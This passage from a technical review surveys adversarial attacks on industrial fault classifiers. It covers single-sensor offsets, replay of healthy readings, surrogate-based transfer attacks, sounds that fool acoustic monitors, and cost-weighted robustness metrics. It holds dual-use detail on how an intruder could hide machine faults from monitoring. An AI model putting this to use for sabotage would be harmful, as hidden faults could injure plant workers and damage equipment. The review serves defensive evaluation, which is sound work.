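The answer on timing can change the result substantially. The server labels 144 windows a day for each motor. Suppose the planner reacts to a single fault label, and the attack succeeds on 99% of windows, independently of one another. The chance of hiding a fault for a whole day is then 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 24%. Causing a needless stop is much easier, since a success rate of only 2% per window gives the intruder a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in a day. Successive windows from one bearing resemble each other, so real successes would come in runs, and an intruder hiding a fault would do better than 24%. He would also do better if the planner waited for several fault labels in a row.

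Timing also limits how much computing the intruder can do. An embedded device may be too slow to compute a new change for every window, but the intruder could prepare one fixed pattern in advance and add it to all of them. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), Basak and colleagues built such patterns against models that predict the remaining life of turbofan engines, and the patterns also worked against models they were not built for.

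### An intruder who can reach one sensor

In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) let the attacker alter only one variable in each sample. They imagine someone who accesses a sensor physically, or through a weakness in its electronics, and adds a small offset to its reading. They consider this more likely than tampering with many sensors at once. Their black-box attack uses the classifier's outputs.

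They used 21 fault types and the normal state of the Tennessee Eastman process, with about 500 samples of each fault, and held back 30% of the data for testing. Their neural network labelled 75.8% of the test samples correctly. They report attack success rates, from which the other figures follow:

| Largest shift, as a share of the variable's value | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack | Misclassification rate under attack |
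| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | – | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| 10% | 36.5% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| 20% | 62.6% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

The percentages apply to values that Zhuo and colleagues had scaled to between 0 and 1. A 10% shift therefore moves a reading of 0.9 by 0.09 but a reading of 0.1 by only 0.01, and neither change is 10% of the temperature or flow an operator sees.

These rates overstate how often an intruder who can reach only one particular sensor would succeed, because the attack searches through the variables until it finds one that works. Zhuo and colleagues also tested the variables separately. Variables 17 and 48 were easy to exploit, while 3 and 26 were among the hardest. A success rate for each sensor is more useful to a plant owner than the combined figure, because it shows which cables and transmitters to protect first.

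Many of the successful attacks would also be of little use to a saboteur. On average, nearly 31 variables could be used to make the network label a sample of fault 4 as fault 11. In the standard list of Tennessee Eastman faults, both are disturbances of the reactor's cooling water temperature, so an operator would probably look in the same place either way.

Zhuo and colleagues then compared their one-variable attack, at the same Euclidean distance, with FGSM and PGD, which altered all the variables. The one-variable attack did about as well as PGD on the chemical plant and better on a dataset of steel plate defects. This shows a weakness in the PGD test, because an attacker who can change every variable can also choose to change only one, so their strongest attack must be at least as harmful. PGD moves every variable by a similar amount, which uses up the Euclidean distance on variables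 that hardly matter.

### When the readings have to agree

An intruder who controls only some of the sensors might replay their old readings from a healthy plant. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba and Taormina, 2019) tested replay against detectors that learn to reproduce normal sensor readings and raise an alarm when the reproduction is poor. If the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the signals, replay increased the number of alarms, because the old readings didn't fit the current readings of the other sensors. If the same threshold held for the Tennessee Eastman process, which has 52 signals, he would need to control at least 50 of them.

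The same study also shows that attackers with partial access can still do harm. Erba and Taormina designed black-box attacks that hid an intrusion from these detectors and worked against three types of neural network. They ran the attacks in real time on a physical industrial testbed, which few studies of altered sensor data have done.

Ordinary gradient attacks have the same difficulty as replay, since FGSM moves each value in the direction that raises the loss, regardless of the other sensors' readings. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which reviews attacks on sensor networks, notes that detectors reject altered data that break the links between channels. Some attacks therefore make only changes that preserve those links. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) learns the links from the data. It looks for weighted sums of sensor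 values that stay nearly constant in normal operation, such as inflow minus outflow in a pipe, and requires every altered sample to preserve them.

Many tests use a weaker condition, requiring only that each value stay within its usual range. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) attacks neural networks that stand in for simulations of a nuclear plant's cooling. The attack changes between one and ten inputs and keeps them within one standard deviation of their averages, so an alarm that checks one channel at a time wouldn't go off. But a pump speed one standard deviation above its average may never occur together with a flow one standard deviation below its own, so a check that compares the two could catch the attack.

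Whether an attack is realistic therefore depends on the checks that the plant runs. If nobody compares the sensor channels, an attack that makes their readings physically inconsistent with each other is realistic too.

### Attacks built on a surrogate

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, tested how well an intruder can attack a model without any access to it. In this kind of attack, called a transfer attack, the intruder alters signals to fool a surrogate model, and the same signals must then fool the real classifier, the target.

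Lee and colleagues argue that PGD and FGSM tailor their changes too closely to the surrogate. Bearing states differ in their frequency content, whichever network classifies the signal. In the CWRU data, healthy bearings had peaks near 4.2 and 8.4 kHz. PGD and FGSM could make a network label an inner-race fault as normal without producing those peaks. The new attack, FITA, also shifts the signal's frequency content away from the average for its true state and towards the average for another. Faulty signals altered by FITA showed stronger peaks near those two frequencies.

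They trained six types of network and used each as a surrogate against the other five, which gives 30 pairs. Three of the networks matter below. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network of fully connected layers, while the LSTM-FCN and GRU-FCN both combine convolutional filters with units that carry information forward in time. Each window held 2,048 readings scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and ε was 0.1, or 5% of the full range. It presumably applied to each reading, since that is how FGSM uses it.

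One set of windows came from the CWRU data and the other from the group's own test rig, which has three bearings on a shaft turning at 900 revolutions per minute. Neighbouring bearings add noise to the signal, as they would in a factory. Both datasets have a normal state and three faults. An attack succeeds in the random scenario if the classifier predicts any wrong state, and in the targeted scenario only if it predicts the wrong state the attacker chose, such as "normal" for a faulty bearing.

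For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran PGD, FGSM and two transfer attacks from image recognition, DIM and TIM. They report the F1 score averaged over the four states, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The means over all 30 pairs are:

| Scenario and data | PGD | FGSM | DIM | TIM | FITA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, CWRU | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Random, own rig | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
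| Targeted, CWRU | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Targeted, own rig | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.57 |

According to the abstract, FITA lowers performance by about 13 percentage points more than existing methods on the CWRU data and 19 more on the group's own rig. Those numbers are closest to FITA's lead over FGSM in the targeted scenario. Its lead over the strongest rival in that scenario is 13 points on CWRU and 15 on the rig. In the random scenario, it leads by 4 points on CWRU and ties with PGD and DIM on the rig. The shift in frequency content seems to help mainly when the attacker needs one particular wrong label, which is the case that matters most for hiding a fault.

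The averages conceal how much depends on the surrogate. These are the scores of one target, the LSTM-FCN, on the group's own rig in the random scenario:

| Surrogate | F1 under PGD | F1 under FITA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| WDCNN (convolutional) | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| CNN1D (convolutional) | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| TCN (convolutional) | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| GRU-FCN | 0.00 | 0.38 |

An evaluator who tried PGD with only the MLP as surrogate would conclude that the target was nearly immune. With the GRU-FCN as surrogate, the same attack at the same budget made the target mislabel every window. The GRU-FCN and LSTM-FCN have almost the same architecture, which probably explains why perturbations made for one work so well on the other.

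Which of these figures to report depends on the threat model. If the intruder can see the labels, he can try all five surrogates and keep the best, so the relevant PGD score is 0.00. If he can't, he has to pick one blindly, and the mean of 0.43 is a better estimate of what he will achieve. A black-box result is of little use to a plant if it is reported with neither the surrogate nor the reason for choosing it.

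Kim and colleagues had found the same dependence a year earlier. Their attack, the spectrogram-aware ensemble method, alters a signal's spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment. Averaged over 20 pairs of networks, it lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on the CWRU data and 38 on their own test rig, compared with 29 and 33 for the best existing attack. On that rig, the LSTM target's accuracy fell by 6 points with an MLP as surrogate and by 88 with a TCN. The two groups share several members, and their rigs had the same arrangement, speed and load, so the later study does not independently confirm the earlier one.

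Kim and colleagues also chose one setting, the time resolutions of the spectrogram, by looking at how far the targets' accuracy fell, which a real intruder couldn't do without access to the targets. The best choice lowered accuracy by an average of 43 points and most of the alternatives lowered it by 41 or 42, so the advantage was small.

A more serious problem is the surrogate's training data. Kim and colleagues used the same trained networks as both surrogates and targets, so the intruder's surrogate had been trained on the same recordings as the plant's classifier. FITA also needs labelled signals from every state to calculate the average frequencies. Anyone can download the CWRU data, but an intruder is unlikely to have labelled recordings of damaged bearings from the machine he wants to sabotage.

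*Robust Adversarial Attacks on Imperfect Deep Neural Networks in Fault Classification* (2024) addresses this shortage. Industrial data are scarce and often poor, so the intruder's surrogate will draw inaccurate boundaries between states, and the plant's own classifier may also be weak. The proposed attack evaluates how confidently the network classifies, then uses the result to choose which wrong labels to target and in what order. On a benchmark and an industrial case, it did better than existing attacks. Attackers can thus partly work around a weak surrogate, and a realistic test should include surrogates trained on less data, from a different machine.

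### An intruder with a loudspeaker

An intruder may not need to break into any device if the sensor is a microphone. In *A Generative Adversarial Network-based Attack for Audio-based Condition Monitoring Systems*, Ba Nabila, Viegas and colleagues (2023) trained a network to produce sounds that make a classifier confuse intact and broken drone propellers. They state the attacker's capabilities more fully than most studies do. They assume the attacker doesn't know the model but can record the drone continuously, play sounds that its microphone will pick up, and obtain recordings of both intact and broken propellers.

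They report a mean success rate of 40%, without defining success. Their comparison with ordinary noise is more informative. They mixed voices, cars and engines into the recordings at the same loudness as the generated sounds, so the difference between the two results shows what the attack adds:

| Network | F1, no added sound | F1, ordinary noise | F1, attack aimed at both kinds of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
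| ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| AlexNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The attacker had poor control over the kind of error. Sounds meant to cause false alarms worked on AlexNet, which labelled 94% of intact propellers as broken. On ResNet-18, they raised the false alarm rate to only 18%, from 16% under ordinary noise. (The paper's text gives a false alarm rate of 0.36% for this network, which doesn't match its table.) Under the same attack, ResNet-18 labelled 29% of broken propellers as intact, so an intruder trying to ground a healthy drone might have helped a damaged one keep flying.

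Ba Nabila and colleagues added the sounds to the recordings by computer. They didn't report playing them through a loudspeaker near a drone in flight, where distance, delay and echoes would change what reaches the microphone. They also say that a simple check on loudness at each frequency would detect the attack because of the added energy. The 40% therefore comes from a test that left out the hardest step of an attack someone might be able to carry out.

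### What incidents show

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues brought together researchers and people from industry to compare research on adversarial inputs with practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify any attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real attack. Their evidence concerns machine learning in general, and little of it is directly about factories.

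There seems to be no public record of an attack on condition monitoring with adversarial inputs. Kim and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Zhuo and colleagues all justify their work with plausible scenarios rather than actual cases. Ba Nabila and colleagues write that adversaries have been trying to defeat audio-based monitors, but they name no incident.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A bearing that seizes after a successful attack looks like one whose fault the classifier missed without an attack. An investigator could tell them apart only by comparing the signal that reached the server with a raw copy stored at the sensor. A company that found tampering would also have little reason to publish it.

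Stuxnet, the best-known sabotage of industrial machines, used a cruder method. The malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them while it interfered with the machines, so the monitoring systems showed a healthy plant. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and its controllers, but they didn't need a classifier's gradients.

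Replay on every channel defeats any classifier that uses only those channels. If a classifier labels 95% of genuine normal windows as normal, it will also label about 95% of replayed ones as normal, whatever state the machine is in. A classifier that was more accurate on normal windows would miss slightly more faults under this attack. Adversarial training can't help, because the replayed windows are genuine normal data. The plant needs a defence outside the model, such as cryptographic signatures that show when each reading was taken, or a separate sensor that the intruder can't reach.

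Adversarial inputs become useful to an intruder when he can't replay everything, for example because he controls too few sensors or can only add to a signal, not replace it. A test limited to realistic attacks should concentrate on those cases. It should still include replay, reported separately, because replay is the only method in this section known to have been used against a real plant.

### If the model does not stay secret

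Many of these tests assume that the intruder doesn't have the model. That may be true when the plant installs it but no longer true five years later. A vendor may sell the same trained network to a hundred plants, a contractor may keep a copy on a laptop, and a dismissed employee may take a copy when leaving. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) argues that, because of surrogate models, it already matters far less whether an attacker has full knowledge of the model or none. The black-box test by Pozdnyakov and colleagues supports this, since hiding the network's internals gave it very little protection.

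An attacker also doesn't have to compute gradients to do the damage that gradient attacks reveal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that he could make random changes, watch the output and keep whatever works best. *CITADEL* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect the jamming of industrial wireless networks, shows that a single black-box test can mislead. Transfer attacks never fooled the second of the system's two stages in 112 configurations, but an attack that queried the complete system 1,000 to 5,000 times per input evaded it more often than white-box gradient attacks did.

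Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key, and the owner can change the key after a leak. A neural network has no equivalent of a replaceable key. The plant can retrain it to get new weights, but the results of Lee and colleagues suggest that changes designed to fool the old network would often fool the new one too, particularly if both had the same design.

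Those who favour realistic tests can reply that secrecy is useful even if it doesn't last. The intruder has to steal the model or work with a surrogate, and both take time and may expose him. Queries are also slow. In the invented paper mill, 5,000 queries through a single motor's sensor would take about 35 days at one window every ten minutes, and the server would record each one. But this protection disappears if he can buy the same product and query it at home.

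Both sides could accept a test whose threat model includes a leak of the classifier. The evaluator would run the attack once with the classifier hidden and once with it known, and publish both rates. On the rig used by Lee and colleagues, the convolutional network WDCNN kept an F1 score of 0.90 or more under PGD in the random scenario, whichever surrogate they used. A plant manager might take that as a reason to buy it. A white-box test on the same windows would show what the score would be if an intruder had stolen a laptop with the model on it.

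## The view that ordinary disturbances should be measured first

Some engineers want a robustness figure to cover ordinary disturbances before it covers any attack. For example, a technician may take an accelerometer off a motor to clean it and screw it back on slightly askew, which changes every later window of data from that motor a little. Bearings also wear, loads rise and fall with production, and a pump may start up beside the sensor.

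Proponents of this view argue mainly that ordinary disturbances happen more often than attacks. Suppose technicians at the invented paper mill remount each of its 60 accelerometers twice a year, and one remounting in ten leads to wrong labels, affecting 12 motors a year. An intruder who came once in 20 years and fooled the classifier on all 60 motors would affect an average of three motors a year. The mill could also replace the guesses about remounting with counts from its maintenance records, but nobody knows how often to expect the intruder.

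If moving a sensor by a few millimetres makes a classifier's labels unreliable, the plant can't use it, however well it performs under PGD attacks. Testing with loose bolts also covers some sabotage, because a saboteur can loosen the same bolts as a careless technician.

### Five changes to a working ventilator

Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, ran such a test in a fibre plant in Xanthi, Greece, where ten centrifugal fans regulate the airflow. They worked on one fan with a 7.5 kW motor and made five changes during planned eight-hour production stops:

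- They moved the vibration sensor about 5 mm sideways and turned it by about 15°.
- They loosened one of the bolts that hold the motor to its base.
- They fitted a new bearing to a shaft that an earlier bearing had worn, so it sat off-centre.
- They partly unscrewed the bolts of the bearing housing.
- They stuck a small magnet on the impeller, the fan's bladed wheel.

They call these changes physical attacks, a term that in their usage includes accidents.

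The monitoring system recorded 4 seconds of vibration once a minute and reduced each recording to four features: the average strength of the acceleration, its peak, the ratio of the two, and the average strength of the velocity. Motor speed, temperature and current brought the total to seven. The two convolutional networks, ResNet50-1D and CNN-1D, took in 50 of these records at a time. The other two networks, both LSTMs, took in 10.

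All four networks came from an earlier study of real faults in the plant's fans. They assign one of four states: normal, bearing fault, impeller unbalancing or support cracking. In that study they labelled between 97.3% and 97.8% of the data correctly. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues did not retrain them before the test. ResNet50-1D gave these results:

| Change to the fan | Most common label | Share of predictions |
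| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned sensor | Normal | 50.4% |
| Loose motor foot | Support cracking | 66.9% |
| Eccentric shaft | Normal | 68.7% |
| Loose bearing cap | Bearing fault | 61.2% |
| Added impeller weight | Impeller unbalancing | 89.3% |

Most of the changes make the network more likely to predict the fault they most resemble. With the misaligned sensor, a further 35.8% of the predictions were support cracking.

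### What the Mean Confusion Impact Index rewards

To compare the networks, Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues propose the Mean Confusion Impact Index (MCII):

MCII = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of physical changes and Cᵢⱼ is the share of predictions under change i that went to label j. The index averages the largest share under each change. For ResNet50-1D it is (50.4 + 66.9 + 68.7 + 61.2 + 89.3) / 5, or 67.3%. CNN-1D scored 67.8%, and the two LSTM networks scored 70.0% and 71.7%. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues treat a lower score as better, so they call ResNet50-1D the most robust. They trained each network only once, so its half-point lead over CNN-1D may be due to chance.

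They introduced the index because they found existing measures too coarse for maintenance. Uncertainty measures show how uncertain a prediction is, but not which wrong label the model tends towards. The attack success rate counts only successes and failures. A planner would want to know whether a disturbance pushes the model strongly towards one fault, since that could trigger a needless repair.

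The full table of labels contains the answer to that question, but the index omits it, keeping only the largest share and not the name of the label. The eccentric shaft (68.7% normal) and the loose motor foot (66.9% support cracking) therefore add almost the same amount to the score, although the first result could leave a badly fitted bearing running, while the second would send a mechanic to the part of the machine with the loose bolt. The index also counts a label assigned with 51% confidence the same as one assigned with 99%, so it doesn't measure confidence, although Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues describe it that way.

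A more serious problem is that the index treats recognising a real imbalance as an error. An impeller with a magnet stuck to it is unbalanced, so the 89.3% is arguably the best result in the table, but the index counts it as the worst failure. If the network had recognised the imbalance every time, its score would have risen from 67.3% to 69.4%, making it less robust by this measure. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues chose the changes to imitate the vibration of faults in the plant's maintenance logs, so a good classifier ought to report those faults.

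When the sensor was misaligned, the fan was still healthy, so "normal" was the right label. The index counts these correct labels, 50.4% of the total, against the network. The useful figure is the other 49.6%, which were false alarms.

With four labels, the largest share can't fall below 25%. A model that spreads its answers evenly over the four labels under every change gets this best possible score, and a program that picks labels at random would come close. A model that always chose the most sensible label would score 100%, the same as one that labelled everything normal.

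In defence of the index, the four labels don't fit these changes exactly. Tightening a bearing cap is cheaper than replacing a bearing, so the label "bearing fault" could lead to unnecessary work, though a model that scatters its labels would cause more. The results would be more useful to the plant if the evaluators agreed beforehand which labels were acceptable for each change, then reported the share of other labels separately for each one.

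### A defence that adds five labels

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues then tried to make the system more robust. They kept ResNet50-1D fixed and trained new classifiers on its internal features. The training data included the real faults and the five physical changes, which now had their own labels. The best of these classifiers, a random forest, reached 96.5% accuracy and an MCII of 0.14%.

The 67.3% and 0.14% figures measure different things, so the drop between them does not by itself show that the problem was fixed. Under the original formula, the index could not have fallen below 25%. The new figure covers only predictions of a wrong fault label, made when the right label had become available.

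In effect, the defence extends the list of faults. This is useful because a mechanic who sees "loose motor foot" knows which bolts to check. But the plant needs labelled recordings of each mistake in advance, which Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues admit are costly, and a technician may still make a mistake that was not recorded. The researchers appear to have made each change only once, so the training and test data would come from the same loosened bolt. The classifier may then have learned incidental features of the recording days, such as the motor's temperature.

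They also acknowledge that they tested a single fan, trained each new classifier once and did not compare the MCII with other robustness measures. The random forest takes up 276 MB, about 90 times as much as the runner-up, LightGBM, which had 96.3% accuracy. That difference in size could determine which classifier is used on a small industrial controller.

### Bearing diagnosis under added noise

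Few plants let researchers loosen their bolts, so most tests of ordinary disturbances add random noise to recorded signals by computer. Researchers state its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise)

P is power, the average of the squared values. At 0 dB, the signal and noise have equal power. At −4 dB the noise has 2.5 times the power of the signal, and at −8 dB it has 6.3 times. The ratio describes the average strength of the disturbance over the whole window, unlike an ε that limits the shift of each reading.

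*A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Ding and Jia, 2026) tested a network that uses both the raw signal and its frequency spectrum. *LSR-Net* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presented a small network for cheap devices and tested it on bearing recordings from Paderborn University. *Global–focal Adaptation with Information Separation for Noise-robust Transfer Fault Diagnosis* (Ren, Gan and colleagues, 2025) combined noise with a change of motor load. The noise was a mix of Gaussian noise and Laplace noise, which has more large spikes.

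| | Ding and Jia | Lee, Shin and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | CWRU, 10 states | Paderborn, 3 states | CWRU, 10 states, changed load |
| Window length | 21 ms | 67 ms | 43 ms |
| Noise | Gaussian | Gaussian | Gaussian and Laplace |
| Accuracy, no added noise | 99.75% | 100% | – |
| Accuracy at −4 dB | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| Accuracy at −8 dB | – | 96.5% | 88.5% |

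These figures are high for signals weaker than the noise, but they depend on much more than the SNR. At −4 dB, Ren and colleagues' network did better than Ding and Jia's, even though it was also tested under a new load. One likely reason is that its windows were twice as long, which lets a network average out more of the noise.

Ren and colleagues also trained on windows from the new load, without their labels, and then tested on those same windows. Their results therefore don't show what happens when the load changes unexpectedly. Accuracy also varied widely between load changes, which the averages don't show. At −8 dB, it was 95% when the load went from 1 to 3 horsepower but only 82% for the smaller change from 1 to 2. The six other methods they tried averaged between 71% and 82% at that noise level.

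Even without added noise, accuracy can vary with the motor's load. *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.1% for an unloaded motor and 95.1% at 3 horsepower, and cautions that performance may differ outside the laboratory.

Ding and Jia trained a separate network for each noise level, and Lee, Shin and colleagues switched to a different noise-removal stage below 0 dB. A plant normally runs one network while the noise around it changes. A curve that joins results from several networks may therefore be better than any single network could achieve. All three groups also trained their networks on noisy signals, so the tests measure how well a network handles a kind of noise that was in its training data.

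Real noise may not be white. Ding and Jia justify the spectral part of their network on the grounds that white noise raises all frequencies equally and leaves the peaks of a fault visible, but a neighbouring gearbox adds peaks of its own. Other noise comes in bursts. *A systematic framework for the identification and statistical quantification of impulsivity* (2026) cites studies of bearings in gas compressors with strong impulsive noise and of bearings near electromagnetic interference. Lee, Shin and colleagues found almost the same accuracy under Laplace noise (97.1% at −8 dB), but each of their spikes lasts for only one reading, whereas a hammer blow makes the housing ring for many readings, much as a pit in a bearing race does.

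The errors were fairly harmless. At −4 dB, Ding and Jia's network mislabelled 89 of 1,187 test windows. It mislabelled no normal windows, so there were no false alarms. In 49 cases the network confused a 0.014 inch pit in the outer race with a 0.007 inch pit in a ball, and in 12 it mistook a 0.021 inch pit in the inner race for a ball pit of the same size. Ren and colleagues found that their network and the networks they compared it with mainly confused the same two pairs of faults. None of these errors would change the repair, so the 92.5% accuracy of Ding and Jia's network probably understates how useful it would be.

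### What random noise can reveal about attacks

If random noise flips a label, a change of that size can cause a misclassification, and an intruder could send the same noisy window. A noise test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case misclassification rate, just as an attack does, but the bound from noise is usually far below the true rate.

The toy classifier from the first section withstands random noise far larger than the shifts of 0.015 that an attack uses to flip its label. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 17 times as large, typically changes the total by 0.25 × 0.1 × √1,664, or about 1. Flipping the label requires a change of 2, so the label stays the same in about 97% of trials.

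Real classifiers behave similarly, as Pozdnyakov and colleagues found on the chemical plant. *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids* (2023) compared attacks with random noise on power-grid data. At ε = 0.04, FGSM reduced the accuracy of one fault classifier to 9% and the basic iterative method to 5%. Random noise reduced accuracy much less.

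Results for WDCNN, an older bearing network, suggest the same conclusion. Ding and Jia trained their own copy, which still labelled about 91% of windows correctly at a signal-to-noise ratio of −4 dB. FGSM succeeded against Chen and Yan's copy on 97.5% of windows, although the attack's energy was only about 1/52 of the signal's. Some of that signal energy probably came from a constant offset rather than vibration. Even so, the attack could match the noise at −4 dB only if vibration made up less than 1% of the signal's energy. The comparison is rough because the two groups prepared the data and trained the networks differently.

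Noise tests can still contribute to a worst-case guarantee through randomised smoothing, which classifies a window by a vote over many noisy copies of it. Suppose a network gives 990 of 1,000 copies the same label at −4 dB. For a signal with a standard deviation of 1, σ is about 1.58 and the certified radius is 1.58 × 1.98, or about 3.1. In a window of 1,024 readings, this covers any attack that changes each reading by at most about 0.1. The guarantee applies only if the plant itself adds the noise and uses the vote as its label. An ordinary noise test reports average accuracy and gives no such guarantee.

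### The reply from those who want worst-case tests

Chen and Yan argue that a system that can withstand deliberate attacks will also cope much better with random disturbances. They report no test with environmental noise, but the argument is sound for disturbances within the limits that a worst-case bound covers.

Many ordinary disturbances are larger than the perturbations in a small-budget attack test. Noise at −4 dB is stronger than the signal, and turning a sensor by 15° may change the readings by far more than any ε at which a certificate is available. A classifier could have an excellent worst-case figure at ε = 0.02 and still raise false alarms after a sensor is carelessly remounted. The ventilator test therefore measures the effect of disturbances that such an attack test leaves out.

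The stronger objection is that ordinary tests cover only the conditions somebody thought of. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues moved the sensor to one new position. Another position might have produced far more false alarms, and an intruder would look for it. Evaluators could answer this objection by setting a range of physical changes, say up to 10 mm and 30°, testing several positions within it, and reporting the worst result next to the average.

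Such a search takes time on a real machine. ResNet50-1D's input window holds 50 one-minute records, so even if the fan ran throughout an eight-hour stop, the team could test at most nine sensor positions with one full window each. A computer can run thousands of PGD steps in that time, which helps explain why there are so many more studies of digital attacks than of ordinary disturbances such as loose bolts.

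## The view that the figure should measure harm to the plant

A wrong label harms a plant only through what a planner, an operator or an automatic controller does next. If the classifier confuses two bearing faults, the motor still gets a new bearing, but if it misses a fault, the line may stop or somebody nearby may be injured. The misclassification rate under attack counts each of these errors as one wrong window. Engineers who take this view want to weight every error by its consequences.

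The weighting matters when a plant pays for a defence. Retraining could halve the misclassification rate without making the plant safer, if it only removes mix-ups between faults and the attack still hides as many faults as before. A simple switch that cuts the power when vibration passes a fixed level would limit the damage from a missed fault, but the misclassification rate would stay the same.

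Champneys and colleagues also want rigorous tests of a monitoring model's security before anyone adopts it where lives or large sums of money are at stake.

### Putting a price on each error

A classifier can miss a fault, raise a false alarm or take one fault for another. At the invented paper mill, the prices might be:

| True state | Label | What follows | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | Normal | The bearing seizes and the line stops for a shift | €50,000 |
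| Faulty | A different fault | The mechanic brings the wrong part and has to come back | €1,000 |
| Normal | A fault | The planner stops the motor for a needless inspection | €500 |

The expected cost per window combines these prices with the confusion matrix under attack:

expected cost = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ P(j | i) · cᵢⱼ

Here πᵢ is the share of windows that come from state i, P(j | i) is the share of those windows that the classifier labels j after the attack, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of that label. Correct labels cost nothing. If every error costs 1, the formula gives the ordinary misclassification rate under attack. Using that rate therefore means assuming that a seized bearing costs as much as a needless inspection.

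Suppose an attack on 1,000 windows from faulty motors makes each of two classifiers mislabel 300 of them, and that the mill acts on every window separately:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows labelled normal | 50 | 250 |
| Windows labelled as a different fault | 250 | 50 |
| Misclassification rate under attack | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of missed faults | €2,500,000 | €12,500,000 |
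| Cost of mix-ups | €250,000 | €50,000 |
| Average cost per window | €2,750 | €12,550 |

The two classifiers have the same misclassification rate, but B's errors cost more than four times as much as A's. The mill doesn't need exact prices to choose between them, since A is cheaper whenever a missed fault costs more than a mix-up.

Weighing missed faults against false alarms is harder, because healthy motors produce far more windows than faulty ones. Suppose one window in 1,000 comes from a faulty motor. Under attack, classifier C misses 10% of the faulty windows and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the normal ones. Classifier D misses only 5% but raises a false alarm on 1%. In a million windows, C misses 100 and raises 999 false alarms, while D misses 50 and raises 9,990. At the mill's prices, C costs about €5.5 million and D about €7.5 million. D becomes the cheaper one if a missed fault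 costs more than about 180 times as much as a false alarm. (The example assumes an attack on every window; a later section deals with the time when nobody is attacking.)

### Which error the attack was aimed at

A confusion matrix under attack also depends on what the attack was trying to achieve. An attack that accepts any wrong label will often end at whichever state lies nearest, and for a damaged bearing that may be another kind of damage. Classifier A's 50 missed faults might only mean that the attack wasn't aiming for "normal". An evaluator can avoid this by letting the attack look for the most expensive label it can reach in each window:

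worst-case cost at ε = (1/N) · Σᵢ max c(yᵢ, f(x')), where the maximum covers every x' with d(x', xᵢ) ≤ ε

For a faulty bearing that label will normally be "normal", the target that a saboteur would also choose in a targeted transfer attack.

Ntalampiras (2022), in *Adversarial attacks against acoustic monitoring of industrial machines*, built a monitor that applies a convolutional network to spectrograms of the sound from fans, pumps, slide rails and valves. He then designed separate attacks to raise false alarms and to hide faults, and defined three figures of merit for judging them. Both types of attack used FGSM, PGD, the Jacobian saliency map attack, which changes only a limited number of values in the spectrogram, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label.

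The same four methods appear in a study of street microphones that listen for gunshots and car crashes, which Ntalampiras published as *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems* (2022). It also uses three figures of merit:

- The success rate is the percentage of sounds that receive the label the attacker wanted.
- The perturbation is the absolute difference between the original input and the altered one.
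- The confidence is the probability that the network gives to its chosen label, as a share of the total over all labels.

The network labelled 99.1% of unaltered sounds correctly. The saliency map attack easily caused false alarms, making nearly every ordinary street sound pass for a gunshot or a crash even at 0.1, the lowest strength tested. Hiding a real gunshot or crash was much harder. FGSM, the most successful attack at this, worked about 15% of the time at a strength of 1, the highest that Ntalampiras tried. He suggests that such sudden, loud sounds are difficult to smooth away, and noticed that the saliency map attack tended to add energy to the spectrogram more than it distorted what was there.

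One combined rate would hide this difference. Ordinary street sounds make up 70% of the recordings by duration, so the best results of the two types of attack would average about 75%. The microphones would still catch about 85% of the gunshots and crashes under attack, but a reader who saw only the average might conclude that they were useless. The average would also change with the mix of recordings, even if the network and the attacks stayed the same.

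Confidence was lower for sounds altered to cause a false alarm than for unaltered ones, so a guard could double-check doubtful alarms. It was about the same for hidden events and unaltered ones, so the guard would have no warning of the more dangerous error. Ntalampiras says the attacks need no knowledge of the classifier, but FGSM as he describes it uses the gradient of the classifier's loss, so these are probably white-box results.

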